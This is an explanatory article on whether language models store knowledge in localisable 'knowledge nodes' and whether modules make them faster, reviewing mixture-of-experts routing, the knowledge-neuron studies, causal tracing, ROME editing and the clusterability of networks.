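# Do language models contain "knowledge nodes", and do such modules make them faster?

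## What would a "knowledge node" in a language model be?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It stores what it learns from its training data, from French grammar to the birthdays of physicists, in its weights (or parameters), the millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the finished model runs. "Knowledge node" is an informal label for a part of the network that holds one body of knowledge, such as chemistry or the Python programming language, and that software can use selectively. People who propose building models from such parts usually hope that the model could answer a chemistry question without using the weights that store the geography of New Jersey, so the answer would come sooner and cost less.

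In its strongest form, the claim starts from the idea that any one question needs only a small part of what a large model stores. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, gives the example of Albert Einstein's date of birth. A model with two billion weights uses some of them to store that date, keeps them loaded in memory and includes them in every computation, although an assistant on a phone hardly needs them. Suppose engineers instead train a model so that each body of specialised knowledge is stored in its own set of weights, while grammar, common knowledge and reasoning stay in a shared core. For each question, a selector would pick the few sets that matter and leave the rest on disk. The hardware would read and multiply fewer numbers, so the answer would arrive sooner, and it would be as good as the full model's.

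Researchers do not use "knowledge node" as a technical term. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a similar idea, "modular regions", along with a rival hypothesis that the connections between components carry the knowledge. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, discuss "knowledge neurons", a few storage units that supposedly hold a given fact, and argue that this picture is too rigid. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) does use the word "node", but for an entity in a knowledge graph, which links people, places and things by their relations. The study scores how much knowledge a model contains about each entity and finds that neighbours in the graph tend to have similar scores. These scores do not show where the model stores that knowledge.

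### One proposal in detail

A short post by rrenaud on the forum LessWrong proposes a mechanism. Software would learn a scheme of subjects from the queries that people send to a leading model, then label the training data by subject. During training, each example would activate only a base model and the components that match its labels. When someone later used the model, the system would extract a small model from the large one for that query, and it would group similar queries so that they could run together. rrenaud expects this to make inference (running a finished model) faster and interpretation easier, since researchers would have a much smaller network to inspect for any given query.

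The reasoning starts from a complaint about ordinary training: "Gradients smear knowledge everywhere." For each training example, the software computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the change that would most reduce the error, and then nudges the weights accordingly. In an ordinary model every weight takes part in every example, so a page about a town in New Jersey adjusts the same weights as a page of Python. Now write the output of a model with switchable components, in simplified form, as

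output = B(x) + m₁C₁(x) + m₂C₂(x) + …

where B is the base model, each C is a component, and each m is 1 or 0 according to the example's labels. The gradient for the weights inside C₂ carries the factor m₂. If m₂ is 0, that gradient is 0 too, and the example leaves C₂ untouched.

The argument is sound so far, and *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) uses a related idea to limit what a region of a network learns. But the argument guarantees less than the proposal needs. The base model B is active for every example, so nothing in the scheme stops B from learning about the New Jersey town along with everything else, and the geography component may then contribute little. The labels also apply to whole examples, so a Python tutorial that uses New Jersey towns as sample data will train the Python component on those towns. rrenaud expects only a rough partition of the knowledge,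 and the post offers no experiment.

### The parts of a transformer

Whether a network has places that could store knowledge depends on how it is built. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original model used 512 numbers per token, and some large models use more than 10,000. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3), each containing an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

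*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the token's running vector the "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is only the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

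Attention moves information from one token to another. For each token, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with the key vector of each token available to that position. It then adds up those tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query more closely. In "The capital of China is", attention can bring relevant information from "capital" and "China" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

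The feed-forward layer then processes each position on its own. Leaving out some constant offsets, its formula is

y = W₂ f(W₁x)

Here x is the token's vector. In the original model, the matrix W₁ expands x from 512 numbers to 2,048, a simple function f replaces every negative number with zero, and the matrix W₂ shrinks the result back to 512. A fourfold expansion is still typical, according to the tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), though many newer models, including Apple's, use a variant with three matrices.

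Each of the 2,048 numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Neuron i owns a row of W₁, call it kᵢ, and a column of W₂, call it vᵢ, so the same formula can also take the form of a sum over neurons:

y = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this sum as a lookup. The key kᵢ matches a pattern in the text, and the value vᵢ pushes the prediction towards the words that tend to follow that pattern. They found patterns that people can recognise, with shallow ones in the lower layers and more semantic ones higher up. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same sum. This sum is the main reason people look for stored knowledge in the feed-forward layers first.

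Another reason is the feed-forward layer's size. If the vector has width d, W₁ and W₂ hold 4d² weights each, or 8d² together. The attention layer has four matrices (for queries, keys, values and output) of about d² weights each, or 4d² together. The feed-forward layer therefore holds about two-thirds of the two layers' combined weights, which matches the share of a model's parameters that Geva and colleagues report.

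### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some models already run only a part of their feed-forward weights. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many small feed-forward networks called experts take the place of the single large one, and each token passes through a few of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the standard calculation. A router, which is a small learned function, computes one score per expert from the token's vector x. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers pᵢ that add up to one. The layer keeps the set S of the k experts with the largest pᵢ, runs those, and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x) in proportion:

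y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in S

If four experts have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, softmax gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The output is then 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x), and the model doesn't run the other two experts. Some models add a shared expert that runs for every token. The model that Wang and colleagues trained has 128 experts per layer and activates 8 for each token. It has 14 billion total parameters, the weights that must be stored, but only about 1 billion active parameters, the weights used to process each token.

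The router in an MoE model chooses experts separately for every token, including punctuation, at every MoE layer. In a model with 30 such layers, a question of 100 tokens involves 3,000 choices. The standard calculation has no step that classifies the whole question as, say, chemistry and sends it to a matching expert. Wang and colleagues point out that the tokens of one input activate different experts, so most or all of the experts run at some point during a task. Pouransari and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, an MoE model has to keep all its experts loaded, which is difficult on a phone.

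### What the label could refer to

At least seven real things could be called a "knowledge node", and they differ in how the system, or a person studying it, picks one out.

| Component | What it is | How selection works |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One hidden unit of a feed-forward layer | Its key matches the token's vector strongly enough to give a large activation |
| Feature | A direction in the activations that corresponds to one recognisable property | A researcher measures how far the activations point that way |
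| Group of weights | Any set of weights that someone marks out within a network | A mask, fixed by hand or by a training rule, switches the set on or off |
| Expert | One small feed-forward network in an MoE layer | The router scores all experts for each token and keeps the top k |
| Slot in a trained memory table | A key and a value, both learned, in a very large table | The layer compares a query vector with the keys and takes the best few |
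| Plug-in module | Extra weights, or stored attention vectors, that software attaches to a model | A user or a classifier chooses it for the whole query or document |
| Entry in an outside database | A text or record stored outside the weights | A search program finds it and usually puts it into the model's input |

Selecting a knowledge node speeds up a model only if it lets the hardware skip the others. Selecting neurons in an ordinary model doesn't, because the software multiplies x by the whole of W₁ before determining which activations are zero. Zichang Liu and collaborators tried to get around this with a method called Deja Vu. According to the newsletter summary *Streamlined Inference*, it uses small additional networks to predict from the input which neurons and attention heads to run.

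A feature is further from being a usable part. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a three-dimensional space in which the direction of the vector (0.8, 0, 0.35) might be the "cat direction". Activations that point nearly that way are a sign that the model is processing something about cats. But a direction can run across many neurons, so there may be no block of weights that an engineer could load to get cats and nothing else. Features can also be much narrower, or more abstract, than a school subject. On his blog in 2025, Simon Willison quoted research from the AI company Anthropic that found a single feature for eyes, which is a distinct unit but not a body of knowledge. It responds to eyes in faces made of typed characters, in code for drawings and in prose in various languages.

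Plug-in modules come closest to what rrenaud describes. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave each domain of text its own feed-forward expert and showed that experts could be added or removed after the initial training. *Do Large Language Models Need a Content Delivery Network?* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving the weights unchanged and storing the key and value vectors that attention layers compute while processing a text. These vectors would then be sent to whichever model needs that text, much as content delivery networks send out web pages.

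The Apple system is the closest to the proposal that anyone has built at scale. Pouransari and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion documents by similarity into 16 clusters, split each into 16 more, and continued to a fourth level with 65,536 clusters. At the levels in use, every cluster has its own block of weights. Given a question, the software finds the closest cluster at each level, fetches the matching blocks and attaches them as extra neurons to the feed-forward layers of a small "anchor" model. For an anchor with 160 million weights, it adds 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion. Nobody has to name the subjects, and the software selects blocks once for the whole text, whereas an MoE router would make thousands of choices.

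Only some of what a model learns could go into a module of this kind. *Memory³* (2024) distinguishes "specific" from "abstract" knowledge. The fact that Beijing is the capital of China is specific, because a recognisable kind of input leads to one fixed output. Copying what followed the same token earlier in a sequence is abstract, because the pattern is clear but the output can be anything. Facts look like good candidates for a separate store. A pattern that applies to every subject does not clearly belong under any one of them, so the Apple team leaves general reasoning to the anchor.

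### Four claims in one

"Knowledge nodes make a model faster" bundles together four claims that need separate evidence:

- The knowledge is localised: it sits in an identifiable place.
- The place is specialised: it serves mainly that knowledge.
- The place is separable: it works without the rest of its kind. A chemistry node may need the shared core, but it should not need the history node.
- The result is faster: using the node lowers a measured cost, such as the time per answer, against a fair comparison model.

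Each of these can hold without the next, as in a library. Suppose all the chemistry books are on shelf 14, so that chemistry has a place. The shelf may also hold cookery books and railway timetables, in which case it isn't specialised. Removing them makes it specialised, but if every page of the chemistry books refers to tables in the physics section, nobody can take the shelf home and work from it. Reprinting the books with the tables included makes the shelf separable. A visit to the library may still take as long as before, because the reader still has to consult the catalogue and wait for a porter, and the other shelves never slowed the reader down.

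The same gaps can occur inside a network. Switching off a certain neuron may make a model worse at chemistry, yet that neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, since networks can store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). A component that responds to chemistry alone may still depend on its neighbours. Geva and colleagues found that the output of a feed-forward layer is a composition of many memories, which later layers refine. All of these components also share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. A later layer may rely on contributions that are lost when engineers remove the other components.

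The Apple system provides evidence on whether separable knowledge also makes a model faster. Pouransari and colleagues timed an anchor with 1.4 billion weights on a single H100 graphics processor. A 20-token answer took 507 milliseconds without the memory, 541 with the memory bank on the graphics processor, and 564 with the bank in the computer's main memory. Over the two answer lengths they tried, attaching the relevant knowledge made the model between 3 and 11 per cent slower, as expected, since the fetched blocks are added to the anchor. They base their case for efficiency on a different comparison, in which their 160-million-weight anchor with its fetched memory performs about as well as an ordinary model with more than twice as many weights. Whether the modules save anything therefore depends on which model would otherwise be used.

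Modules can also save computation without having the other three properties. Wang and colleagues found that the experts in a standard MoE model sort tokens into classes such as prepositions and definite articles. An MoE layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts does the same amount of arithmetic per token whether the experts divide tokens this way or each cover a different science. So an MoE model's speed is not, by itself, evidence that its experts are knowledge nodes.

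## Are facts stored in particular neurons or layers?

Researchers have tested localisation most closely on single facts, such as the name of Ireland's capital. These are easy to test because a model either completes the sentence correctly or doesn't. But a knowledge node would hold far more than one fact, and a subject such as geography could have its own region of the network even if its separate facts had no fixed locations. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and their largest model has eight billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. Early claims were about individual neurons, and later ones were about whole feed-forward layers.

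### Patterns in a feed-forward layer

The search grew out of the idea that feed-forward neurons act as pairs of keys and values. To test this idea, Geva and colleagues sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They ran every training sentence through the model and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that most activated each sampled neuron. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

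They found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows, and one in layer 13 to text that stops partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". But the average neuron had 3.6 patterns, and many of these hardly counted as knowledge. A neuron in layer 5 responded to text ending in the word "press", whether the sentence was about pressing a button, talking to journalists or a wrestling move called the Gorilla press.

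The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value vector into a ranking of words, then checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The words almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers, the share of neurons with a match rose to only 3.5 per cent, though this was thousands of times the rate for random guesses.

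A layer's output also usually depends on many neurons together. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. When one neuron's top-ranked word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word, such as "the" or "of". These results support the idea that feed-forward neurons store patterns from the training data, but they don't show that any neuron holds a fact.

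### Looking for Dublin

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made that stronger claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They worked with BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Their version has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into a prompt with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They then looked for neurons whose activity at the gap raises the probability of "Dublin".

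To score a neuron, the software raises its activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the answer:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation for this prompt, P(v) is the probability of "Dublin" when the software fixes the activation at v, P′ is the slope of P, and α runs from 0 to 1. The software approximates the integral with a sum of 20 steps. This technique is called integrated gradients.

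Because the formula varies only one neuron, the integral has a simple value. The slopes along the way add up to the total change, so

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 with the neuron at its normal value and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.15. Apart from approximation error, the score is how much the probability would fall if only that neuron were switched off.

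A high score on one prompt doesn't show that a neuron stores the fact, because the neuron may only help with the grammar of that sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore used ParaRel, a dataset that phrases each relation in several ways, and kept 34 relations with an average of 8.6 phrasings each. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by enough of the phrasings. They first set this threshold at 70 per cent, then adjusted it in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

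For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the filter left two neurons, number 2,141 in layer 9 and number 1,122 in layer 10. The average across all facts was 4.13. Dai and colleagues tuned the filter until it produced these small numbers, so they are not a discovery about BERT. A looser filter would have left more neurons for each fact.

They then collected sentences from the web that mention both Ireland and Dublin, hid the word "Dublin" from the model and measured the two neurons again. Their average activation was 6.36 for a sentence describing Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 for one about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in "Ireland's famed city". So the neurons respond more to the statement about a capital than to the two names occurring together.

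The overlap between facts suggests that some of the neurons found for the capital of Ireland would also respond to a sentence about the capital of Denmark. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of what the method finds may therefore be tied to the relation "is the capital of" rather than to Ireland.

### Switching the neurons off

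In their main test, Dai and colleagues changed the activations of a fact's neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer. Setting the activations to zero lowered that probability by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17 per cent. These are relative changes, so the average fall would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43.

For comparison, they picked other neurons by a simpler rule, which scores each neuron by how active it is and then applies the same filter across phrasings. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 per cent, so the most active neurons are not necessarily the influential ones. The comparison is weak evidence about storage, because the main scoring formula selects neurons by how much zeroing them lowers the probability, and some drop is therefore built into the selection.

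Rewriting a fact is a harder test, because the way the neurons were selected does not guarantee success. For ten facts per relation, Dai and colleagues changed the value vectors of the selected neurons by subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases. The same operation on an equal number of random neurons never succeeded.

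They also tried to erase whole relations. For "place of birth", they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts of that kind and set their value vectors to zero. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, roughly doubled on prompts about birthplaces and rose by 1.1 per cent on prompts about other relations. For "work location", the effect was less specific, as perplexity rose by 141 per cent on prompts about that relation and by 10 per cent on prompts about others.

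These 20 neurons are the closest thing in the study to a knowledge node, because they matter much more for one kind of fact than for others. But they cover everyone's birthplace and no other facts about people, which makes them very different from a node for "chemistry" or "New Jersey". Dai and colleagues also tested only four relations this way.

### Grammar in the same layers

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to a rule of grammar instead of a fact. The rule is that English requires "those horses", not "that horses". They took 1,000 sentence pairs that differ only in whether they follow this rule and searched BERT for the neurons that raise the probability of the correct word.

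The search found two neurons. The one in layer 9 appeared for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". The one in layer 10 appeared for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of the combinations with "that". Both are in the upper layers, where the method also finds the neurons for facts, and the search singled them out about as clearly as it does those neurons.

When Niu and colleagues zeroed the plural neuron, the probability of plural words fell, even for words they hadn't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several", so its effect is general. But the probability of "scattered" fell too, and that word isn't plural, only more common before plurals; English also allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. They propose that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which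 people can often describe in linguistic terms but which don't amount to knowledge.

They also object that the effect is small. Zeroing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect forms in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, they cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

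If feed-forward neurons store all kinds of patterns, we should expect grammar and facts to occupy the same layers, and Geva and colleagues had already found patterns for word endings and television shows in the same network. The discovery that grammar and facts share layers counts only against the idea that facts are stored separately. The weak effects are a stronger objection. Dai and colleagues described their experiments as a proof of concept on about four neurons per fact, and they expected that including more neurons would raise the success rate. They may well be right, but each added neuron weakens the claim that a fact is stored in only a few.

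### The neurons depend on the wording

The filter across phrasings assumes that a fact has the same neurons however someone asks about it, and it discards every neuron that breaks this rule. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues examined what it throws away. They ran the search separately for each phrasing and computed a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for more than one phrasing) / (all neurons found for any phrasing)

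Suppose four phrasings yield five neurons each, and only one neuron appears twice. There are then 19 different neurons, and the score is 1/19, or about 0.05. If all four phrasings yielded the same five neurons, the score would be 1.

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 2 (seven billion weights) and Llama 3 (eight billion). They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a low threshold. To guard against the flaws of any one technique, they used three localisation methods and counted only the facts that were inconsistent under all three. The share was 42 per cent in GPT-2, 55 per cent in Llama 2 and 77 per cent in Llama 3. It was higher in the newer models, but three models are too few to tell whether size or something else explains the rise.

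The remaining facts counted as consistent only by a generous standard. In Llama 3 their average score was 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the method, so more than four-fifths of the neurons the search found for such a fact appeared for only one phrasing.

Chen and colleagues erased the neurons found for one phrasing of inconsistent facts in Llama 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the erasure scored 0.34 for that phrasing and 0.04 for the others, so the model could still produce the fact when asked differently. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings together raised the score on the other phrasings to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50.

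The architecture makes this dependence on wording less surprising. Attention mixes information about the surrounding words into a vector before it reaches a feed-forward layer, so a new phrasing produces a different vector, which can match different keys. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the strongest attention scores for a prompt, the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons changed little. They conclude that attention selects which neurons express a fact for a particular query.

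They still consider the neuron the most natural unit of study, and they see the original claim as a simplified case of a better one in which neurons belong to queries. They also offer an improved search, which favours neurons with high average scores across phrasings and little variation between them. On inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons it selected scored 0.30 on the other phrasings and raised perplexity by only 9 per cent.

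This is a real improvement on both earlier options, but it falls well short of removing a fact. If it is the best that can be done with neurons, a system that loaded only "the neurons for Dublin" might lose the answer whenever a user phrased the question in a new way.

### Spare copies

A fact can also have several sets of neurons for the same prompt. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes sets that can each express a fact without the others, and calls this "degeneracy", a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. One of its examples is the statement that Delta was the dominant variant of COVID-19 in September 2021.

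Their method groups a fact's knowledge neurons by the weights that connect them. The distance between neurons in adjacent layers is 1/|w|, where w is the connecting weight, so strongly connected neurons count as close. The method gradually raises a distance limit and links neurons whose distance is within it. It keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of limits and that give the answer a high probability on their own.

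In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32 per cent on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60 per cent. For facts with two groups, the figures were 7.9 and 53 per cent. The model could usually still give the answer as long as one group remained active.

The size of this contrast depends on the grouping method. When Chen and colleagues grouped the neurons with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, the two averages were 34.42 and 38.86 per cent, which shows hardly any redundancy. Their method also keeps only groups that work alone, so it can find redundancy but can't measure how common it is. It does show that GPT-2 has more than one route to at least some facts.

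Redundancy makes experiments that switch neurons off harder to interpret. If either of two groups of neurons is sufficient to recall a fact, zeroing one of them barely changes the answer, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with the fact. Superposition, the sharing of neurons among many features, may add to the difficulty. Defenders of knowledge neurons could therefore reply to Niu and colleagues that zeroing a handful of neurons would rarely reverse a prediction if others could take over. But that reply implies that a fact with several backup sets of neurons has no single location.

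### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) shifted the focus from neurons to layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and developed a technique called causal tracing. The technique runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

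1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the software records every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the input vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The rest of the prompt stays intact. The model no longer has a clear signal of which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise is the same, but the software puts back one recorded vector, at one word and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

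The result for each vector is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect means the restored vector carried information the model needed. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last word of the subject ("Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of feed-forward layers at that word, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

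To explain this, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model has stored about the building as it processes the last word of "Space Needle". In their account, the outputs of these layers accumulate in the residual stream, and attention layers higher up then copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

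Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons near the top of the network, but they examined only the position of the gap, where BERT predicts the answer. Meng and colleagues traced every position in a different model and found the middle layers important at the subject's name. These differences may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Later tracing results are mixed. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing on a two-layer toy model and found higher scores for the first feed-forward layer, which fits the idea of early recall. Niu and colleagues found no clear division between an early site and a late one when they traced grammatical agreement, and many of their traces for facts also lacked this division.

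### What ROME changes

Tracing only follows activations through a network whose weights stay fixed. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether the weights of a middle layer can hold a fact. It changes only the second matrix, W₂, of one chosen feed-forward layer.

ROME treats this matrix as a memory, but not one neuron at a time. The key is the whole list of neuron activations at the subject's last word, 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and the value is the whole output vector. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The software first computes a key k* for "Space Needle" by averaging the activations over 50 short random lead-ins. It then searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it replaces the matrix W with

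Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, computed from a sample of Wikipedia, records which activations tend to occur together. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, the desired output, because the denominator cancels. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. This number is close to zero if k has little in common with k*, which limits the edit's effect on other memories.

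"Rank-one" means that the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Adding it generally changes all ten million or so entries of the original matrix. So although ROME edits only one layer, it doesn't put the fact in a small group of neurons.

Meng and colleagues tested the editor on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. The table gives the main results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. The first three columns are percentages of cases, and the combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

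| Method | New answer more likely than old | Same result for rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep their answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons did little better than making no edit. The method may have been at a disadvantage because it was developed on BERT and tested here on a different kind of model, although Dai and colleagues had expected it to generalise easily. Further training changed the answer but also spread it to similar subjects, which ROME mostly avoided. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, the same wrong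 answer it had given before the edit.

However, the new "fact" is narrow. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits work in one direction, so a statement about the Space Needle and one about Seattle's landmark need separate edits. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", a mistake that a person who had learned of the change would not make. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. In systematic tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, the direct edit succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time, but the scores for reversed statements and synonyms were much lower.

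### A good place to edit need not be where the fact is

Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as support for their account of storage. Edits worked best at the subject's last word and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. But this comparison averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the match holds for individual facts.

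The experiment used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by overwriting stored information, ROME should be less effective on those facts when it edits its default layer, layer 6.

Hase and colleagues found no such tendency. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. At most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer for ROME to edit explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

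ROME almost always succeeds, which is a reason for caution because it leaves little variation between facts for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task that, like tracing itself, used prompts with noise in the subject.

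A likely explanation is that the model's answer depends on the total of what all the layers add to the residual stream. In a much simplified case, suppose layers 3 and 17 each add 2 points to the score of "Seattle", and nothing favours "Paris". If an edit to layer 6 adds 7 points to "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" by 7 points to 4, even though layers 3 and 17 still contain what they did before.

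Tracing doesn't locate storage directly either, because it measures which vectors carry the information while the model runs. A vector in layer 15 may carry something that a much earlier layer wrote into the stream. ROME's formula can treat any matrix as a memory, so it doesn't show where a fact is stored. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same formula to three different sets of matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

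Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well, based on earlier work in which changing the order of a transformer's layers made little difference. Hase and colleagues cite other work in which swapping layers arbitrarily did great damage, and they consider it an open question why writing a fact into the "wrong" layer still works.

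Tracing still has some use despite the dispute. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the subject's last word is important, and ROME does work better there than at other words. Hase and colleagues limit their conclusions to short English prompts and warn that models larger than GPT-J may behave differently. They also suggest more broadly that understanding a model's mechanisms may not show how to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues reject this, arguing that the feed-forward layers were too narrow a target and that researchers should study whole circuits, including attention.

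Editing a fact requires only one layer whose output can outweigh the others. To keep the fact on disk as a knowledge node until someone asks for it, an engineer would have to find every part of the network that contributes to it, and neither causal tracing nor ROME identifies all of those parts.

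## Do ordinary networks divide into modules on their own?

The experiments on single facts did not test whether a network has larger regions, such as one for a whole subject. Researchers call such a region a module, but they use the word in two senses. A structural module is a group of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of neurons or weights that does one job, so removing it ruins that job and does little other damage. Researchers can look for structural modules in the weights alone, but they have to run the network to find functional ones. A knowledge node would have to be a functional module, and it would be easier to cut out if it were also a structural one.

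### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in networks that classify images. They treated each weight as a link between two neurons, with a strength equal to the weight's size regardless of its sign. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 groups, X₁ to X₁₂, while trying to cut as few strong links as possible. Their score for the result is

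n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links from group Xᵢ to other groups, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strength of all the links at each neuron in Xᵢ. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of link strength that runs between groups. Isolated groups would score 0 per cent, while 12 equal groups picked at random would score about 92 per cent.

Some clusters appear by chance in any set of uneven weights. To control for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of a trained network, shuffled the weights within each layer, and ran the same algorithm on each copy.

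One of their networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Its average n-cut was 10.02, compared with 10.17 for the shuffled copies, which means that about 83.5 per cent of the link strength ran between modules instead of 84.7 per cent. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it is reliable, because in all five training runs the real network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The gap grew to about seven points (70 against 77 per cent) when they switched off random neurons during training (dropout) and then removed 90 per cent of the weights (pruning).

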